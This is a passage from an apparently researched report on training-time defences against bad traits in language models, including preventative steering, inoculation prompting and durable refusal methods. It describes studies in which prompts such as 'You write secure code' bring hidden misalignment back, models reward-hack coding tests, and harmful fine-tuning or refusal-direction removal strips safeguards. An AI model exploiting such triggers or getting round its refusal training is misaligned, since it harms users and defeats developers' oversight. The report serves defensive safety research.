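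The researchers also measured the direction in which training pushed the model's internal activity. Without the vector, training pushed it slightly towards the evil direction (a cosine of 0.0122, where 1 means exactly along it). With the vector, the push reversed (−0.0214). After training, with the vector removed, the protected model's activity lay further from the evil direction than the original model's. The parameters had overshot along that direction, as the simple model predicts. But the protected model still scored 33.3 for evil, so it must have learned some of the trait in another way.

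Overshoot in behaviour was clearer when Grant and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to be fairly malicious (a score of 34.3). More training on malicious examples left it at 30.3 without the vector and 2.1 with it. In a more malicious model, the benefit grew from 8.9 points to 88.4 as the steering got stronger, a dose effect one would expect from the comparison with drugs.

The reversed push explains only some of the protection. When the researchers forced training to push against the evil direction, without using a vector, the model's score after one round of training was 0.5 instead of 90.0, so the direction of the push can make a large difference. But removing the reversed push from the training signal during preventative steering raised the score only from 23.6 to 43.2, which means something else was also protecting the model.

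In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tried the method on data that doesn't teach bad traits, including correct medical answers and answers the model had written itself. During training, they steered the model toward either sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination (inventing information). When they stopped steering, both traits fell from their original levels to about zero. The last row of the table describes this case.

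They also compared preventative steering with steering a finished model. Teaching a model 1,000 recent facts raised its accuracy on them from 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Steering the finished model enough to reverse this increase cut its accuracy on the new facts to 37%. With preventative steering, accuracy was 79%.

### Side effects on refusal

Supplying a model with one trait can change its other traits. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three aligned models on data that taught either hallucination or sycophancy, then tested them on a standard set of harmful requests.

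| Model | Trait | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, strongest steering | Trait score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
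| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Steering against hallucination restored refusal much more than it reduced hallucination. Fine-tuning on invented answers seems to have damaged refusal, so the vector may mainly have prevented that damage. Tang and colleagues compared the steered models with unsteered copies that had the same fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether refusal ended up stronger than in the original models.

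Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. The larger Qwen model did no worse on the harmful requests in the table, but on another test its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge and coherence scores hardly changed in any of the experiments, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the changes in refusal. Each result comes from a single training run, and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

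### What if the supplied trait is good?

The same equation predicts harm if a developer uses a vector to supply a good trait during training and then removes the vector. Suppose a model and its ordinary training data both have an honesty level of 60, and the vector adds 20. Training then lowers the parameters' contribution to 40, which keeps the total at 60, and removing the vector leaves the model less honest than it was before training. This could happen by accident if a developer fine-tuned a model with a safety vector switched on and released it without the vector.

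There doesn't seem to be a published test of this prediction. Grant and colleagues came closest, because one of the six traits they studied was optimism. When they supplied optimism while training a model on optimistic answers, the model learned less optimism. Supplying a good trait can therefore reduce how much a model learns it, but this doesn't show that the trait would fall below its original level on ordinary data.

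A cruder experiment suggests that harmless data might not protect the model. Grant and colleagues trained a model on normal answers while forcing the training signal towards the evil direction, and its evil score rose from 0 to 97.7. But they did this at every layer, and pushing in this direction also made models much less coherent. Supplying a good trait would probably have a milder effect.

A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could fine-tune copies of an aligned model on its own harmless answers while applying a safety vector at a different strength to each copy, then remove the vector. A control copy would get the same training without the vector. If stronger vectors left the models less safe than the control, that would be a harmful rebound like those seen with drugs. Chen and Arditi have already used nearly the same design for bad traits.

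### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting supplies the bad trait through words instead of a vector. Two 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, described the method, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. Suppose some of the training data contain code that passes the one test provided but fails on everything else. The developer adds an instruction to each training prompt asking for such code, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Wichers and colleagues recommend the instruction that most strongly brings out the bad behaviour in the model before this training, since they expect it to give the most protection.

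One explanation is that the instruction makes the bad answer more probable. Training pushes a word's score up less when the model already gives that word a high probability. If the instruction raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7, the push on the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, which puts less pressure on the model's general behavior to change.

Grant and colleagues found some support for this. Inoculation prompts raised the typical probability of a word in the malicious answers from about 2.5% to 3.5%. Preventative steering lowered it to 1.9% at a strength that still gave good protection, so the two methods seem to work somewhat differently. Inoculation also weakened the push towards the evil direction without reversing it, and caused much less overshoot. In the model that started with an evil score of 34.3, single inoculation prompts lowered the score to 25.5 on average, while steering lowered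 it to 2.1.

Both methods can also block harmless learning. Grant and colleagues put all the malicious answers in capital letters, so an ideal method would let the model learn to write in capitals without learning to be malicious.

| Protection during training | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Preventative steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Preventative steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
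| Preventative steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Inoculation with 10 alternating prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Inoculation with 3 alternating prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Inoculation with a single prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

The settings that nearly eliminated the malice also blocked most of the capitals, but this trade-off depends on the training method. With Tan and colleagues' procedure, a single malicious prompt let through 39% of the capitals, while the evil score was still only 10% of its unprotected level.

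Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting to train its Claude models. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company tested it on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. According to *Conditional misalignment*, they reported that it reduced the resulting emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

### When the behaviour comes back

These reductions apply when the model is run without the inoculation prompt. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts brought the behaviour back. They trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well by default, but became misaligned when told that it was evil or when told "You write secure code".

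In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same kind of training and found that even the harmless prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers. The original model and a copy trained on secure code did not respond this way to harmless prompts, so the inoculated model must have acquired this tendency from its training on insecure code.

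In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those examples. The researchers inoculated ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine copies, but putting the instruction back in the prompt brought it back in those nine almost every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought it back too. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only prompts very close to it restored the persona.

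The rise from 31% to nearly 100% differs from drug rebound, which follows the withdrawal of an influence, because here the persona appeared when the influence returned. The 31% also comes from tests without any such instruction, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of inoculation.

Other ways of diluting bad training data can have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal conditions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked it to format its answers like code.

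Dubiński and colleagues also found a problem with the earlier control experiment that trained models on insecure code requested for a legitimate reason. When they made the test questions resemble those training requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, and GPT-4o only 0.3%.

### A special word for bad behaviour

Ordinary prompts share words and meanings with many other prompts, which may be one reason the behaviour spreads to those too. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by inventing a word, which ordinary users would therefore never type. They further trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about AI systems that misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode and behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice about money, health and extreme sports, with a system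 prompt that used the invented word to indicate that the model was in this mode.

Without the word, the model gave dangerous advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model without the extra documents. But the protection weakened when the prompt contained a related ordinary word.

| System prompt | Dangerous advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 0.21 | 0.17 |
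| Assistant in sandbox mode | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Assistant in simulation mode | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Assistant in quarantine mode | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0.00 and 0.02, so the cues were harmless until the model had learned the bad behaviour. After it, with "quarantine" in the prompt, the model trained on the extra documents was about as likely to give dangerous advice as the model trained without them. The cue seems to have cancelled the documents' protection but done little further harm.

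The method was also hard to tune. It was ineffective in a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results in one with 550 billion. Using six times as many documents increased dangerous advice from 0.26 to 0.38, possibly because the model learned more from the descriptions of misbehaviour than from the limits placed on it. Ordinary inoculation prompting was better at preventing dangerous advice and about as good at preventing broader misalignment.

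### Is the trait prevented or made conditional?

Inoculation could work in two ways. The model might learn less of the bad trait, because the prompt already accounts for the answers. Or it might learn the trait fully but show it only when its input resembles the training prompt. Testing the model without the prompt can't show which of these happened.

Grant and colleagues found evidence against a purely conditional explanation, in which the model just learns to tie the trait to a cue. If that were right, any prompt should lower the evil score, but random prompts left 97% of it in place and neutral ones left 95%. Random steering vectors were equally ineffective.

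Other results from the same study suggest that the training conditions still matter. Replacing the system prompt used in training with Qwen's default lowered the evil score from 31.6 to 1.2 for inoculation and from 33.3 to 4.8 for preventative steering. The unprotected model's score fell by only 6.7 points. Most of the trait remaining after either method was therefore tied to the original system prompt. A developer who tested only with a different prompt would have thought the protection was nearly complete.

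Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied what makes a cue effective. Their inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. They compared many other prompts with the training conditions, both by wording and by the internal activity each prompt produced just before the model answered. Similarity in internal activity predicted misalignment better than similarity in wording (correlations of 0.89 and 0.67). This could explain how a prompt about secure code can have a similar effect to one about evil.

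The 48.1% alone doesn't measure a hidden trait, because a model with no harmful training may also behave badly when told to be malicious. The original model needs to be tested with the same prompt. Harmless cues provide better evidence because they have little effect on the original model. Judged by those cues, inoculation often leaves some of the trait in place, though usually less than unprotected training would.

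A relearning test, like those used for unlearning, could help show how much of the trait the model learned despite inoculation. If inoculation prevented the learning, the inoculated model should need about as many harmful examples to acquire the trait as the original model does. If a few examples are enough, the model had probably already learned most of it.

### Reasoning traces and narrower triggers

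Adding written reasoning to the training data seems to make the behaviour harder to bring back. Dubiński and colleagues used answers from another model, Qwen3-32B, to train DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an inoculation prompt that presented this as a game. They then tested DeepSeek with the prompt restored.

| Training answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Written without reasoning | 18.4% |
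| Written with reasoning, which the researchers then deleted | 6.3% |
| Written with reasoning, which the researchers kept | 3.1% |

The researchers suggest that the reasoning works like a longer inoculation prompt, because it gives an innocent explanation for each wrong answer, such as that the user wants one. But most of the improvement appeared even when they deleted the reasoning. The answers themselves may have been different, or the empty reasoning section left behind may have had its own effect.

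Training a model on its own answers can also help. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

These differences may partly explain Anthropic's better results, since its models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. Cheating on a programming task may also be less closely associated with malice than the behaviour in some of the other experiments. But MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the models without the training prompt, so the 75% to 90% reduction doesn't show how they would behave with a similar prompt.

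Newer methods try to narrow the triggers. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports fewer surprising triggers with a related method based on adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only for examples that contain the bad trait. It gives the clean examples a variety of other prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated ones and ones that directly contradict the inoculation prompt. The model therefore sees good behaviour alongside many of the prompts that might otherwise become accidental triggers.

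## How can developers limit the harm if a safeguard is lost?

The harm from a lost safeguard depends mainly on what the model can still do without it, so developers can limit the harm by removing dangerous capabilities. They can also make refusal harder to undo, and they can test before release how dangerous the model would be if it stopped refusing.

What a developer can do depends largely on who controls the model's weights, or parameters. The developer runs a closed-weight model and users send it requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model, switch off its filters and train it further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI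 could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it doesn't control the copies.

### What each choice leaves behind

Someone who disables refusal in a successfully filtered model gets a model that complies but lacks knowledge of the dangerous subject. Teaching it the subject takes data and effort, as O'Brien and colleagues found with biology. This is the main argument for removal, and it is strongest for open-weight models, where the developer can't rely on any other defence.

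A model whose harmful knowledge has been removed might still be able to look it up. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web more effectively than novices, so a model that knows a subject may also get more out of a search than one that doesn't. They know of no direct test of this in large models, so it is hard to say how much protection removal gives once a model has search tools.

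Counteracting keeps knowledge that vaccine researchers and security teams need. It also costs less, because a developer can add refusal training to a finished model, whereas a mistake in filtering the training data may show up only after a long training run and force the developer to start again. Counteracting is also easier to revise, because a developer can loosen the policy with more fine-tuning if the model refuses too much, but would have to teach a filtered model the missing subject. These advantages matter a lot for hacking, where attackers and defenders use many of the same skills.

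### Should capability control be a separate goal?

In their February 2026 position paper, Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment aims to make a model follow human intentions and values, which depend on context. Attackers exploit this dependence on context by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control would set limits that apply in every context. For example, a model would not give detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whatever reason the user gave.

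Developers can enforce such limits through the training data, the model's parameters or the system around the model. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining all three, because each can fail by itself. They consider control of the training data the most robust defence for models with open weights, and checks outside the model the best defence against a model that pieces together something dangerous from harmless facts.

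Models need limits separate from alignment because current models are not perfectly aligned, and people can train the alignment out of open-weight models. A perfectly aligned model might not need these limits.

A more serious objection is that removal is futile, because knowledge in a large model may be so interconnected that removing the dangerous part would damage general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that removal doesn't have to be perfect, because making a capability harder to recover stops most attackers, who have limited resources.

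This reply works better for closed models, where each attacker has to overcome the defence separately. With an open model, one well-funded group could restore the capability and share the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than disabling refusal, so fewer groups could do it, but one group might be enough to make the capability available to others.

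The reply also weakens the original claim. Siddiqui and colleagues define capability control as making sure nobody can elicit a capability, but here they defend it as making it hard to elicit. Refusal training does that too, though attackers can usually overcome it with much less effort.

### How long do stronger safeguards last?

Developers will often keep a dangerous capability because it is also useful, so researchers have looked for ways to make refusal more durable. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of such methods often report that their methods withstand training on thousands of harmful examples or more. When other researchers test these methods, the best have lasted only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

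In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported more bluntly that a few dozen training examples could undo existing methods within minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still gives several hundred steps as the limit. All the results for the four methods below come from their developers, so they may not hold up as well in independent tests.

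### Addition by Subtraction

Refusal often depends on a small part of the network, so damage to that part can disable refusal. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) try to spread refusal across more of the network by training a model to refuse without that part.

They first find the neurons whose activity differs most between harmful requests and similar harmless ones. They switch off the most important of these and train the model on pairs of better and worse answers. As training continues, they switch off more, until all the original refusal neurons are off and the model has to refuse by other means. Finally, they switch them all back on, so the old and new mechanisms work together. The training set had only 2,000 examples, half of them about safety.

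Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested the method on four aligned models. The first two result columns in the table show average harm scores, from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a fully harmful answer). The last column shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after being reworded, for instance as role play.

| Model | Refusal neurons disabled | Refusal direction removed | Reworded requests |
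|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

The researchers searched for refusal neurons again after the training, so the results in the first column don't only show that the models had stopped relying on the old ones. Disabling three times as many neurons raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The models also had no training on reworded requests, which suggests their refusal had become more robust in general.

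In control experiments with the Gemma model, targeting the refusal neurons and switching them off gradually both helped. The gradual method lowered the first score from 0.71 to 0.23, while switching off all the refusal neurons at once lowered it to 0.38. The same training lowered it to 0.50 with random neurons switched off and to 0.52 with none switched off.

The side effects were small on the tests used. Knowledge and reasoning scores fell by less than four points at worst, and truthfulness scores rose by 9 to 14. The models refused between 1% and 4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, about the same as before. But that test had only 100 requests, and the training data included other requests from the same collection. A rival method, Deep Refusal, protected Llama-3-8B nearly as well against removal of the refusal direction but made it refuse 48% of the harmless requests.

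Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test their method against harmful fine-tuning, which could weaken the new refusal mechanisms along with the old ones. The method may be more useful against direct edits, which can remove a base model's own tendency to refuse along with the refusals added later. Spreading refusal across more mechanisms might therefore reduce the chance that such edits leave a model more harmful than its base model, but testing this would require comparing the edited models with their base models.

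### Safety data in pretraining

Developers can also teach safety during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* tested this with safety reflections, which are passages assessing whether text is safe. It compared models trained on these reflections only after pretraining with models trained on them both during and after pretraining.

Both kinds of model stayed safe after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning soon removed the habit of reflecting from models that had learned it only after pretraining, but the habit held up better in models that had learned it during pretraining as well. These models were also better at recognising unsafe text, perhaps because they had seen reflections in a much wider range of contexts.

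*Safety Pretraining* uses a similar control, giving models with different pretraining data almost the same safety training afterwards. Such comparisons can show that safety data in pretraining helps, but not whether the benefit comes from the timing or just from the larger amount of safety data. To separate the two, researchers would have to give both groups the same total amount of safety data.

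The main drawback is that a developer has to prepare the data before pretraining and can't apply the method to a finished model. The method may also make the base model safer. Huang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning returns a model to about its base model's level of harmfulness. If this holds generally, a model with a safer base would also be less harmful after losing its safeguards.

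### Choosing fine-tuning examples

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can also weaken a model's safety by accident when they fine-tune it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* tries to prevent this by leaving out the training examples that would change the model most.

The method calculates how much each example would change the model's parameters, then trains on the 20% of examples for which this amount is closest to the median. The researchers tested the fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models described earlier, along with copies trained on randomly chosen examples. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded and how much of the original safety margin remained after small random changes to the parameters.

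| Examples used | Harmful requests that succeeded, Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful requests that succeeded, Llama-3.1-8B | Safety margin kept, Qwen | Safety margin kept, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Largest effect | 18.4% | 15.1% | 62% | 72% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% | 73% | 78% |
| Moderate effect | 5.8% | 4.9% | 83% | 88% |

Every model was fine-tuned on the same number of examples, so the differences don't come from the amount of training. Choosing the examples with the smallest effect kept models safer still, but lowered their scores on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Assessing the examples also takes extra computing power. The method protects only against accidents, since someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards has no reason to use it.

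### Protecting a fine-tuning service

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. The company still runs the training, so it can add safety data of its own. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, describe a method called SafeHold that does this with eight harmful requests and one standard refusal. At each step, training minimises

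L = L_customer + 0.6 L_opening + L_refusal

L_customer is the usual penalty on the customer's data. L_opening is the KL divergence between the current and original models' predictions for the first word of a reply. L_refusal is the prediction penalty on the whole standard refusal. Protecting the opening alone would not be enough. In one test after harmful training, a model had at least a 90% chance of opening its reply with a refusal for 32 requests, but it went on to give harmful content for 22 of them.

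Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples each. Afterwards, 95% of harmful coding requests succeeded without the defence and 23% succeeded with it. The defended models wrongly refused 2.7% of harmless requests. They scored 10 points higher on a programming test than the undefended models, but this doesn't show whether they lost skill relative to the original models. The method doesn't protect models with open weights, because an attacker who runs the training can leave out the extra terms.

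### Testing for the worst case

Ordinary safety tests examine a model as the developer releases it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that such tests give only a lower limit on the harm an open model could do, because users can change the model afterwards. It recommends that developers fine-tune a model for harmful uses themselves and test the result before releasing the weights. A release decision depends on how dangerous the fine-tuned version is, whether or not it is more dangerous than the base model.

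Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version only to stop refusing, and it refused almost nothing while keeping its general abilities.

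They compared the fine-tuned models with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open models from other companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

In biology, fine-tuning raised many scores, partly because the model no longer refused. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how, lower on OpenAI's other biology tests, and about the same on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

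The extra training made little difference in hacking. The original model had not refused any of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor use of time and tools. It scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area.

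Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This supports their conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk, because it would have stood out less against fine-tuned rivals, but it doesn't help show that the absolute risk was low. The dataset they used to fine-tune gpt-oss was also fairly small and left out some skills, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model.

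The study's results are also consistent with the view that filtering has to catch nearly all the relevant documents. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two models also differ in other respects.

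Few developers have published tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) later described the release of two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own safety tests and a worst-case fine-tuning study, and four outside organisations tested for dangers including biological weapons, hacking and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

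Government institutes have also begun to test open models. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a preliminary assessment that found the open model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Such a ranking doesn't establish how capable someone could make the model with further training.

Test results can also go out of date quickly. Thinking Machines Lab notes that by April 2026 Anthropic had reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks without human guidance. The poor hacking results for gpt-oss therefore don't show what newer open models could do.

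### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has to choose between removing a dangerous capability and training the model to refuse. Let p be the chance that the safeguard is lost, H the harm that would follow, and e the share of that harm that removal would prevent. Let B be the benefit forgone, because removal also takes away useful knowledge. Removal is the better choice when

epH > B

In this invented example, B = 20, e = 0.8 and, in most cases, H = 100. The choice then flips when p is 20 / (0.8 × 100), or 25%.

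| Situation | p | H | Harm prevented by removal (epH) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | 5% | 100 | 4 | Counteract |
| Closed weights, customers can fine-tune | 40% | 100 | 32 | Remove |
| The same, with a defence during training | 10% | 100 | 8 | Counteract |
| Closed weights, catastrophic harm | 5% | 1,000 | 40 | Remove |
| Open weights | 90% | 100 | 72 | Remove |
| Open weights, more durable refusal | 60% | 100 | 48 | Remove |
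| Open weights, similar open model already available | 90% | 20 | 14.4 | Counteract |

Open-weight models have a higher p because their safeguards are much easier to remove, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report adds that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so releasing one model openly could also raise p for another.

More durable refusal always helps, but with these numbers it changes the choice for open weights only if it brings p below 25%. H should be the harm a stripped model could do, which may be greater than what its base model could do.

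Removal also has to work well enough to justify the benefit the developer gives up. With open weights and p at 90%, e has to be above about 22%. If users could easily supply the missing knowledge through a search tool, e might be lower, and removal would provide too little protection to be worthwhile.

In the last row, H counts only the harm the new model would add beyond what existing models already make possible. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both used this kind of comparison. Wallace and colleagues warn that under this approach, a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could take open models to a dangerous level. A developer should therefore also set a limit on the total harm it is willing to make possible.

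Nobody knows p or H precisely, and a mistake is much harder to correct after an open release. Thinking Machines Lab recommends widening access in stages, for example starting with monitored use, a fine-tuning service or access for vetted defenders. This delays the benefits of open weights, but the developer may discover that its estimates were too low while it can still withdraw the model.
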